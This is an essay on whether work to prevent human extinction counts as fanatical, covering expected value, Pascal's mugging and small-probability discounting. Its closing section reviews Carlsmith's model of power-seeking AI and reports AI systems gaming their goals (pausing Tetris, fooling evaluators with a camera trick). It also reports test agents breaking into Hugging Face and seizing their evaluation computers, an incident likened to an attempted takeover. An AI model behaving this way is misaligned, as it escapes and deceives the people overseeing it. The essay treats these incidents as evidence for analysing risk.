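# Whether Preventing Human Extinction Is a Fanatical Bet When the Threat Is Plausible

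## What the charge of fanaticism means

In moral philosophy and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny probability can determine what to do if the stakes are high enough. Critics have called it fanatical to try to prevent human extinction, whether from an engineered pandemic, an asteroid, a nuclear war or an artificial intelligence that nobody can control. They object that people who put money or a career into such work give up benefits they could be sure of for a tiny chance at an enormous one. Defenders answer that trying to stop everyone from dying is among the most ordinary aims a person can have.

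Both positions appear in a short argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. *Paper summary* (Thornley, 2022) condenses *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a working paper on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main concern, of present choices. A reader commented under the post that many effective altruists give to a fund for the long-term future rather than to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do per dollar, and that this was already quite a lot of fanaticism.

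One commenter disagreed, writing that it did not seem fanatical to try to reduce the chance of everyone dying "when you have a specific mechanism ..." and the mechanism does not look all that unlikely. The commenter added that many belief systems besides longtermism would recommend trying. The reader (hereafter "the respondent") still found it fairly fanatical, because although the chance of a catastrophe may well be high, any one person can lower it only very slightly. The respondent quoted Thornley's example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI with human values for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money could almost certainly help many people. The commenter objected that voting and activism would then be fanatical too.

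Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* gives two figures for what "not all that unlikely" might mean: at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within the writer's lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological threat does. Nanda believes both claims and thinks that together they are enough to support most of effective altruism's main practical conclusions, without any premise about the value of future people.

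The commenter and the respondent hardly differed over what to do. The respondent had never opposed acting fanatically and thought the arguments for it were very strong. The commenter wanted to reserve "fanatical" for stranger behavior, such as spending a career looking for ways to create infinitely large baby universes because the search slightly raises the chance of infinite value. Both granted that there was something weird about that. The respondent was using the word for poor odds of making a difference, and the commenter was using it for a way of reasoning in which a large enough payoff outweighs any odds, however poor. The philosophical literature is mostly about the second meaning, and it starts from expected value.

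### Expected value, Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Suppose a charity can spend its budget in one of two ways. A vaccination drive will certainly save 10 lives. A research project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 20,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed:

- vaccination: 1 × 10 = 10 lives
- research: 0.001 × 20,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 20 lives

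Someone who always picks the higher expected value funds the research, knowing that it will probably come to nothing. The vaccination drive is a safe bet, an option sure to do a modest amount of good, and the research is a long shot, an option with a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Few people would find it outrageous to choose the long shot at these odds. But if the chance falls to one in a billion and the prize rises to 20 billion lives, the expected value is still 20 lives. It is also 20 lives if the chance is one in a trillion and the prize is 20 trillion lives. If the prize can keep growing, then however low the probability, a large enough prize will make a person who maximises expected value choose the long shot.

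Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, gave the best-known argument of this kind. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses a finite amount of worldly pleasure if not. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so it hardly matters how good the evidence for God is. A common reply is that one can also imagine a god who rewards unbelief and punishes faith. Unbelief then has infinite expected value too, and the calculation no longer favours either option.

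Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite payoff with a very large finite one. An unarmed stranger promises to use otherworldly powers to save 10^20 lives (a hundred million trillion) in exchange for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying and put the chance that the promise is true at 1 in 10^15. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then 100,000 lives, far more than you could save by spending the money in it any other way. If you object that the chance is much lower, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

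One reply is that the promise becomes less believable as it grows, with its probability falling at least as fast as the number of lives rises, so the expected value does not increase. A participant in the Forum discussion of *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* was suspicious of such replies. This writer argued that the stakes can be set high enough to outweigh any common-sense prior, and that people usually come up with their reasons for not paying because they have already judged that paying would be ridiculous. That seems a fair description of how most of us react to the story, but it does not show that the reasons are bad. The mugging also clearly differs from a pandemic, because the only reason to pay the mugger is a number the mugger made up. Expected value alone does not capture this difference, since a one-in-a-million chance counts the same in the sum whether it comes from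 decades of accident records or from a stranger in an alley.

### Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) sets out these reactions as two opposed theses. One is fanaticism, the view that arbitrarily small probabilities can carry arbitrarily great weight if the stakes are high enough. Roughly, if you can choose between a sure outcome and a gamble that will almost certainly end badly but has a tiny chance of a prize, there must be some prize so good that you ought to gamble. This holds however good the sure outcome is, however bad the outcome of losing is, and however small the chance of winning is, as long as it is above zero. Likewise, there must be some disaster so terrible that you ought to accept a sure misfortune to avoid a tiny risk of it.

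Anti-fanaticism is the view that sufficiently small probabilities carry only limited weight, whatever the stakes. On this view, for at least some sure outcome and some tiny probability, no prize is good enough to make the gamble better than the sure outcome. Tarsney argues that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. On his account, it permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing versions of each view.

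Tarsney illustrates how hard fanaticism is to accept by imagining humanity choosing together between two options. The first guarantees a very good future for all sentient life on Earth, with large populations living in prosperity, justice and happiness for hundreds of millions of years. The second offers a one-in-a-googol chance of something even better (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and otherwise all life on Earth is immediately annihilated. If fanaticism is true, we would be obliged to take the gamble as long as the better future were good enough. The fanatic would then be accepting near-certain extinction, because fanaticism does not favour keeping humanity alive as such.

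The thesis also doesn't specify how good the prize has to be. It requires only that some prize be good enough, so a fanatic could turn down every long shot they are ever offered because none of the prizes is big enough. Someone can also take a long shot without being a fanatic. For example, an anti-fanatic who rejects long shots only when the chance of success is one in a trillion or less can consistently fund research with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

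Caution about risk does not by itself avoid fanaticism. Someone might value lives saved by their square root, so that each further life adds a little less than the one before. In the charity example, this person prefers the vaccination drive, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of the square root of 20,000 is worth about 0.14. But if the research prize rises above 10 million lives, they switch to research. They need a much larger prize than someone who simply counts lives, though however small the probability, some prize is large enough. To avoid fanaticism this way, they would have to put a ceiling on the value of outcomes that no number of lives could exceed.

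The Forum's wiki entry, *Fanaticism*, defines the term slightly differently, as an apparent problem in which moral theories rank a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large value above a guaranteed modest one. That definition already contains a criticism, whereas Tarsney's names a position that someone might hold for good reasons, which is how the respondent on the Forum could accept the label cheerfully.

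Strictly speaking, then, "fanatical" describes views about rational choice, not actions such as making a donation or pursuing a career. When people apply the word to an action, they can reasonably be taken to mean that the only case for it depends on giving great weight to a tiny probability because the stakes are vast. The charge fails if the action can be justified without the vast stakes, even if those stakes inspire the person acting.

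### Zeal and sacrifice

In everyday speech, a fanatic is someone with too much zeal, who talks only of one cause and cannot listen to objections. This kind of fanaticism has little to do with probabilities. A volunteer can campaign fervently for malaria nets, which are about as safe a bet as charity offers, and an accountant can calmly send a monthly cheque to a project that is very unlikely to succeed.

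Critics who call a view "fanatical" sometimes mean that it is demanding, in that it asks people to give up a great deal. Hayden Wilkinson's case of Dyson's Wager helps to distinguish demandingness from fanaticism. In Wilkinson's *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a donor has $2,000 to give to charity. One organisation hands out bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. Another does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe, and there is a minuscule chance that the donation will let worthwhile life carry on indefinitely. Choosing positronium is a clear case of fanaticism, but it costs the donor no more than choosing bednets. A moral view that told the well-off to give half their income to the bednet charity would be extremely demanding without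 being fanatical, because it would not rely on tiny probabilities.

Sometimes the two do occur together. Tarsney points out that there is a very small chance you are carrying a new pathogen that has caused no symptoms yet but could wipe out humanity. If human survival is worth enough, maximising expected value might require you to give up restaurants and concerts for good and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Most people will resist this, and it is hard to tell how much they object to acting on such a small probability and how much to making such a large sacrifice.

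### Why extinction work attracts the charge

Dyson's Wager is a philosopher's invention. Extinction is where real people have published sums of the same kind. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, even on a conservative estimate of what is at stake, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. (An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential; extinction is one kind.)

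Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point lowers its probability by 1 in 100 million. For that reduction to be worth a hundred times a million lives, or 100 million lives, the future has to hold about 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. It could hold that many, since ten billion people per century for the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable would make 10^17. The calculation also assumes that a life in the distant future counts for as much as one now. On these assumptions, a donor who could either save a million people for certain or reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.999999% should choose the second without hesitation. People who call the work fanatical have this kind of verdict in mind.

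Some of the figures are more extreme. Thornley reports Toby Newberry's estimate that finding every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would cost $1.2 billion and lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10^24 or more. The best charities that help people now yield 0.025 lives per $100. On these figures, the same amount spent on the survey yields around 300,000 additional lives in expectation, almost entirely because the estimate of future people is so large.

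Calculations like these support a very strong conclusion, which people arguing about fanaticism tend to conflate with two weaker ones. The weakest claim is that work against extinction does enough good to justify the resources it uses. A stronger claim is that some of the money or talent now going elsewhere would do more good if moved to this work. The strongest is that this work should take priority over any certain good, however large.

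The three claims need different support. Whether an asteroid survey is worth its price depends on the price and the danger. Showing that it deserves more money also requires knowing what it already receives and what the next dollar would do there and in its alternative use. The commenter on the Forum, who appealed to belief systems of all sorts, was defending the first claim and perhaps the second. Bostrom's calculation is much closer to the third, and finding it absurd is no reason to doubt the other two. Even his figure does not fully support the third claim, because on the conservative estimate, reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth about 100 million lives, so a sure way of saving a billion people would still come first.

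## Whether to test the chance of the catastrophe or the difference an action makes

People who argue over whether work to prevent extinction depends on a tiny probability often have different probabilities in mind. One is the baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the action in question. Another is the risk reduction that a whole programme of work achieves, such as everything a country does to stop engineered pandemics. A third is the part of that reduction that comes from one person's career or one dollar.

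Suppose some mechanism has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and 10,000 people who spend their careers on it would together bring the risk down to 0.9%. That is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, so each person lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million on average. With 8 billion people alive, even so small a reduction saves 800 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. If the programme costs $10 billion, the average dollar lowers the risk by 1 in 10 trillion.

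| What one counts | Probability | Present lives, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1 in 100 | 80 million at stake |
| Reduction by all 10,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million saved |
| One person's average share | 1 in 10 million | 800 saved |
| One dollar's average share | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 saved |

Every row describes the same work, but someone who practises small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, will judge it differently from row to row. With a threshold of one in a million, they would consider the programme but none of the careers that make it up. The total expected value is the same however the work is divided, since 10,000 people at 800 lives each come to 8 million lives, as do 10 billion dollars at 0.0008 lives each.

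The 800 is an average, and one person's contribution may be far from it. The first few hundred people in a field probably do the most useful work. The last to join may take jobs that equally good people would have filled.

### The case for looking at the baseline risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) criticizes people who dismiss a gamble as a Pascal's wager because its payoff is big. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the size of the payoff isn't the flaw in Pascal's wager. A big payoff does not imply that the odds are tiny or that opposite possibilities cancel it out, as rival gods do in Pascal's case. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thought it had a substantial chance of working, but people heard "a thousand extra years of life" and assumed the chance must be negligible.

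The physicist Isidor Rabi had made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard was trying to get Enrico Fermi to worry about nuclear chain reactions, and Fermi called them a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would be alarmed if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

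Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* applies this reasoning to AI. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody argued that the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was big enough to make up for it. Brennan thinks 10% is too high and, if pressed, would say perhaps 1%, but still considers preparing for something merely unlikely to be ordinary foresight. People reason about 1% chances all the time (roughly 1% of people have red hair), and if a library gives out free ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten which day, nobody thinks it Pascalian to drop in.

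In the ice cream example, going to the library gives you the entire one-in-seven chance of ice cream, and signing up for cryonics likewise gives you whatever chance of revival there is. But nobody can reduce a 10% risk of extinction to zero by taking a job in AI safety. Brennan's argument therefore fits a government much better than a job-seeker. Brennan wants a law against deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned with human values, and a legislature that passed one might remove a good part of the danger. For a legislature, the baseline risk may be close to the right number to test.

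### The objection that only the difference counts

A sympathetic reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety suggested a better version of the complaint, which is that a typical person can influence the risk only by a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk itself is not vanishingly small. The respondent on the Forum raised the same objection.

The principle behind it is hard to deny. When you are deciding whether to act, anything that will happen either way gives you no reason to choose one option over the other. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and nobody could change its course, that risk would not be a reason to build rockets. The baseline risk does limit how much an action can reduce it, since nobody can lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. So if the baseline is tiny, any reduction must be tiny too. But when the baseline is large, the reduction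 could be large or small, and Brennan's interviewees had given only the baseline.

A commenter on the Forum copy of Brennan's essay thought that critics who compare longtermism to Pascal's wager have another probability in mind, the small chance that the future will contain septillions of people. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction soon makes that chance smaller still. This is a fair criticism of sums like Bostrom's, but how much smaller the chance becomes depends on whether the risk recurs. A 10% risk in this century alone takes only a tenth off the chance of a vast future. If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have about a 1-in-80-million chance of lasting another ten thousand years. The criticism doesn't apply to the 800 lives in the example above, because those people are already alive.

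### Voting, chicken and a lifetime of donations

The commenter replied that voting and activism would then be fanatical too, and the same reasoning applies to other ordinary actions. Buying less chicken helps chickens only if it happens to make the shop order one fewer shipment, and that in turn makes the farm raise fewer birds. A $25 gift to a bednet charity is unlikely to trigger another distribution. A single vote almost never swings an election, and missing one lecture will almost never keep a student from getting a job. The commenter thought it a mistake to require each action in a collection of very similar ones to have a reasonable chance of making an impact.

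The respondent answered that probabilities lie on a continuum and that the chance of success in these cases is probably much higher than the chance of averting an existential catastrophe. The commenter disagreed, at least about voting, and thought that the chance of personally averting a catastrophe was higher than the chance of swinging the next US presidential election. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) reports an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With 150 million voters, that is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million. The average worker's chance in the example, 1 in 10 million, is slightly above that range.

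The respondent also replied to the cases of chicken and bednets. One gift or one meal may well change nothing, the respondent said, but people usually give regularly or give up meat for good, and over a lifetime they more likely than not save lives or avert suffering. The commenter asked why anyone should add up a lifetime of donations but consider a single career in isolation. The respondent said that a career also lasts for decades, so the two commitments are similar in size.

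It is a good reply, because the commenter's examples are of two sorts. Each extra bednet does some good regardless of the others, so someone who buys enough of them will almost certainly save a life. But an election has only one result, as does humanity's encounter with a given danger. Someone who votes in fifteen presidential elections is still very unlikely to decide any of them, and the average person who works on a single danger for forty years has a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. A reader of Nanda's essay drew a similar line between extinction, which either happens or does not, and climate change, which everyone can make slightly less bad. Adding up one person's actions over time therefore gives the donor and the vegan a high chance of making a difference, but not the voter, the activist or the person working on pandemics. To get a high chance in those cases, one has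 to add up different people's actions.

The commenter was willing to do that, and asked why the individual should be the unit. The commenter argued that a person is a series of brain states that cooperate with later ones, and that cooperating with other people differs only in degree. The respondent found it more natural to say that we are individuals who make individual choices, and accepted that voting and activism are fanatical too.

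The respondent's view has some merit. I can decide now to give every month and be fairly confident that I will, but I can't decide that 9,999 strangers will join me. Some people also want their careers to have probably made things better, so a career that will almost certainly prevent no catastrophe disappoints them even if its expected value is high. That wish is understandable, but it concerns the worker's own record more than the people who might die.

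### How far one can slice a risk

Lewis points out that one can make almost any precaution look negligible by dividing it finely enough. Lewis's example is looking both ways before crossing the road. Lewis starts from about 2,000 injuries a year in the United Kingdom, a population of 70 million and one crossing per person per day, and guesses that not looking makes a crossing a hundred times as dangerous. Each crossing without looking then carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, so someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 would never look. But on the same figures, never looking would give a person roughly a one-in-five chance of serious injury over eighty years of daily crossings, and if nobody in the country looked, there would be some 200,000 injuries a year.

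Safety engineering has the same structure by design. A pilot who skips the briefing on engine failure will probably be fine, because the aircraft has another engine and other people have done their jobs. Yet people don't regard these briefings as a form of Pascal's mugging. Engineers try to keep the passengers' safety from depending on any one person's work, so the better they succeed, the less difference each of them makes. Lewis hopes that work against extinction will become similar, with many people each reducing a remote risk a little further.

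Lewis had proposed that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is at least one in a million. The road example led to an amended version, which requires only that the probability reach this level under at least one reasonable way of grouping acts. Much then depends on what counts as reasonable, because with no restriction any futile act could pass by being part of some large and successful group.

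One can divide up the outcomes as well as the actions. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers a donor called Shivani who has $10,000 to give. On Kosonen's figures, her donation would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion if given to AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if given to pandemic prevention, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if given to asteroid detection. Spent on bednets, the same money would save about two people from malaria. To model the view that Shivani should ignore such small chances, Kosonen sorts the possibilities into those where AI destroys humanity whatever she does, those where it does so unless she donates, and those where humanity is safe from AI regardless. If Shivani ignores the second group because its probability is only 1 in 10 billion, giving to AI safety is no better than doing nothing, and she should buy bednets.

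But this is only one way of sorting them. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others, and one could treat each as a separate possibility. Then even someone with a high overall chance of averting catastrophe could find that every scenario falls below the threshold, and ignore them all. Kosonen finds no principled way of sorting that is sure to dismiss the chance of making a difference when, and only when, that chance is small.

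### What happens if everyone ignores their share

Kosonen also describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems are available, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to use. Suppose, for example, that 3 million systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. But an operator who ignores one-in-a-million chances will not fire, to save the cost. If every operator follows this rule, no system fires and the asteroid almost certainly kills everyone.

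The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those standards. As a remedy, Kosonen proposes a principle called Collective Difference-Making, under which people should take others' choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. On this principle, the operators should fire. Shivani should not ignore her chance either, since she and other donors together could plausibly achieve at least the 1-in-100,000 reduction in Thornley's example.

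The principle doesn't oblige anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. Either the mugger has magical powers or he does not, so a billion people who hand over their wallets are together hardly more likely to get the reward than one person. The operators' chances, however, are independent and accumulate. Comparing individual odds would miss this difference between the mugging and much extinction work.

It is harder to explain why a group's chances should bear on one member's choice. Kosonen considers several answers. Perhaps groups have reasons to act, and their members have reasons to do their part. Perhaps one can contribute to an outcome that is still undecided without being the person who decides it. On evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had done them, your decision to fire is evidence that people like you will fire too.

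This view also has awkward results. It requires deciding who belongs to the group, and whether that includes future generations or aliens who face the same choice. It also makes what you ought to do depend on how many others are in your position. On this view, a lone operator facing the asteroid should stay home, while one among 3 million should fire. That is backwards on the numbers above, because the lone operator's shot is more likely to save the world. Its chance is one in a million, while a shot by one of 3 million operators matters only if all the others miss, so its chance is about 1 in 20 million.

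Kosonen does not need to settle any of this. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, people who discount small probabilities should still count their contribution to preventing extinction. If it is not, discounting leads groups into disaster and is implausible for that reason. The second half of this argument seems to me more important, because a person who maximises expected value does not need the collective principle. For example, an operator among 3 million would multiply a 1 in 20 million chance by 8 billion lives, get an expected 400 lives saved, and fire.

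### A large effort and its next dollar

Yudkowsky rejects any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff to justify a large project. A reader asked him whether the size of the good at stake was therefore a bad reason to give $100 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The reader, who later gave the money, suggested that MIRI might have a decent chance of reducing existential risk but that the gift would raise that chance only minutely. Yudkowsky answered that in any large effort that must either succeed or fail, each added unit of work will have only a small probability of changing the outcome. He said it would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and people used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

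On this view, one judges whether something is a wager by the whole effort, and chooses between projects by the effect of the next dollar. This avoids the absurdity of approving a programme while rejecting every contribution to it, but it does not show that the programme works. In one calculation that Yudkowsky discussed, a speaker put the chance that humanity eventually builds advanced AI at 80%, the chance that such AI kills us without safeguards at 80%, the chance that we manage the safeguards at 40%, and the chance that current work is the reason we manage them at 30%. The product is about 7.7%, which is too high to call Pascalian. A critic objected to the last factor, arguing that a donor would need to be 30% confident of having picked an organisation with which we live and without which we die. Raising the first two factors, which make up the danger, would not answer that objection.

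### Shifting a risk that already exists

Both sides on the Forum spoke of the chance that a person's work prevents a catastrophe. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks this description of the choice is misleading. It suggests that humanity will go extinct unless you act, and that your act has only a slim chance of success. In reality, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of not surviving, and you can move a little probability from one to the other. A voter is in the same position, since their preferred candidate already has some chance of winning.

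Two choices based on Tarsney's model illustrate the difference. In the first, the cautious option saves 1 person for certain, and the bold option has a 0.2% chance of saving 1,000. In the second, the outcome is uncertain whichever option you choose. The cautious option gives a 49.9% chance that 1,001 people live, and otherwise 1 does. The bold option gives a 50.1% chance that 1,000 people live, and otherwise nobody does. The bold option is better by one expected life in both choices. But in the second, every outcome has a probability of about a half, and the only small number is the 0.2-percentage-point difference between the options.

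Tarsney suspects that we talk about tiny chances because we are thinking about the difference we make, when we ought to care about how well things turn out. The chance of making a difference may not be small either. If history is sensitive enough to minor events, any choice might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The useful quantity would then be the slight imbalance between those two chances.

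This choice matters a good deal to anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. Under one proposal, tail discounting, you disregard the very best and very worst outcomes of each option up to some limit of probability, say 0.01% at either end. An extinction risk of 1% is far too large to disregard under this rule, so lowering it by 1 in 10 million counts in full. If the baseline risk were one in a million, you could end up disregarding all of it, and lowering it would count for nothing. For anyone who accepts this rule, then, the commenter was right to look at the baseline risk. Tarsney concludes that the rule doesn't remove what people found fanatical, because if the chance of extinction is 50%, a tail discounter will give up just as much to lower it very slightly as someone who maximises expected value.

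Redescribing the choice therefore doesn't remove the respondent's unease. Anyone who balks at giving up a sure life for a 0.2% chance of saving 1,000 will probably also balk at the version with even odds. Satisfying this intuition in every case requires a rule that always prefers some sure improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the baseline. Tarsney proves that such a rule has bad consequences. Suppose you will receive $1,001 whichever of 1,000 equally likely balls comes out of a machine. For each ball in turn, someone offers you a sure dollar if you agree to give up the $1,001 should that ball come out. If you think a 1-in-1,000 shift is too small to outweigh a sure dollar, you accept every offer. You then gain $1,000 but are certain to lose $1,001, because one of the balls must come out. If your threshold is smaller, the same problem arises with more balls. In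 the asteroid case the choices were divided among several operators, but here one person makes all of them.

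## Judging whether the mechanism is plausible

So far we have taken the size of the baseline risk as given. Real dangers don't come with a known probability, and we can't estimate one from past human extinctions because there have been none. The commenter on the Forum relied instead on knowing how everyone might die, meaning a chain of events that we can write down and investigate.

For an engineered pandemic, the chain of events might be as follows. Someone alters a pathogen so that it spreads easily and kills nearly everyone it infects. It escapes from a laboratory, or someone releases it on purpose. It spreads worldwide before anyone can make a vaccine or isolate the sick. Eventually it also kills the people on remote islands, at polar stations and in bunkers.

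In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collect evidence on most of the steps by which an engineered pathogen could cause human extinction. Scientists do modify pathogens in ways that make them more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times. Many countries ran bioweapons programmes in the twentieth century. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents and failed because it lacked technology and expertise that more people now have. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth, so a disease can be extremely lethal or spread extremely widely, though none has yet done both. There is least evidence that a disease would kill the last survivors, since none has ever come close to killing everyone.

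Nobody can check Pascal's mugger's story this way, because there is no evidence to consult. People can also intervene at links in a causal chain. Stricter laboratory safety makes an escape less likely, and prototype vaccines for the most dangerous viral families would slow the spread. If the catastrophe requires every link, cutting the probability of any one of them by a fifth cuts the whole risk by a fifth.

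### Threats and counter-threats

A mechanism also helps with the rival-gods objection that Pascal's wager faces. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, David Thorstad (2025), a philosopher and critic of longtermism, calls the general version the naming game. When someone argues from a small chance of enormous stakes, an opponent can name another small chance that points the other way, and both can continue indefinitely. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", when everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and a "time of Carol", when a dictator of that name will torture all living beings. It would be silly to answer by inventing a benevolent Darryl. Thorstad thinks the right answer is that both stories are implausible, and that serious hypotheses also need to be compared for plausibility.

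The hypothesis at issue is the time of perils, on which extinction risk is high now and will be very low if humanity survives this period. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad objects that the versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims: that risk this century is something like 10–20%, that it drops by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it then stays down for a million or a billion years without exception. He sees no reason to assume that the probability of all these claims being true together is anywhere near 1%. One could make countless strong claims about the far future, most of them incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities.

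Chappell replied that he used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works to readers whose starting assumptions were close to his, and that the carol stories are far less credible than the time of perils. He and Thorstad agree that credibility has to settle the matter, but disagree about how credible the time of perils hypothesis is. A case for preventing pandemics that counts only people already alive does not need this hypothesis, though Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown the near-term risk from AI or biology to be high.

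To offset the case for pandemic prevention, an opponent would need comparable evidence that prevention might kill everyone. There is sometimes reason to think it might, since research meant to prevent a pandemic can start one if a sample leaks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar worry about joining the AI company Anthropic to help shape the character of its models. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, but he was less sure than he would have liked, because it might also be speeding up a dangerous race. An estimate of the value of such work has to subtract these harms. They differ from rival gods in that evidence about leaks or competition between companies can show whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

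### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Describing a specific mechanism can make a threat seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to judge the probability of events in 1983. Some judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations. The others judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, which could also happen without an invasion. Yet the forecasters asked about both events gave an average probability of 0.47%, while those asked only about the suspension gave 0.14%.

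Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the break in relations a cause, which makes the story more coherent and so makes it feel more probable, even though each added event is one more thing that has to happen. An account of how everyone dies can lead readers into the same mistake. If each event in a chain has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 33% for five events and 11% for ten. The usual remedy is to estimate a probability for each step and multiply them.

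### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one route to catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had come true. He considered AI systems that can plan, understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at something like science, hacking or persuasion. He worried that such systems, if their goals differ from ours, would try to gain power because it is useful for almost any goal.

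| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
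| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six estimates, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5%. A reader who thinks each estimate should be half as large will get about 0.08%, because halving six factors divides the product by 64. That reader and one who accepts the original estimates could both be reasonable at every step. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the steps gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and he asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative.

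Setting out the steps lets people see where they disagree. Carlsmith gave a probability of only 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of human control, because a trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas and people would have strong reasons to respond. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the steps further, separating, for instance, whether a system knows it is in training from whether it seeks power. Evidence can then be applied to a particular step. Around 2022, the best examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal were almost comic. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used a camera trick to make people believe a robot hand was doing its task.

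A more serious case came in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main difference was that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim at full control. The incident makes power-seeking by deployed systems more plausible than it was in 2021, though it fell far short of causing a trillion dollars of damage.

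Carlsmith's estimates for the first steps in the chain are the most out of date. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's figures from a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did about 40% of these jobs acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Treating Carlsmith's first two steps as certain and leaving his other estimates unchanged would raise the final probability from 5.1% to 9.9%.

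Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also introduce biases, and Carlsmith listed several of them. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they tend to give later steps the probability those steps seem to have today. People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. And a catastrophe can happen without following the listed steps. For example, Carlsmith's 5% would not include AI systems that seized power without meeting his definition.

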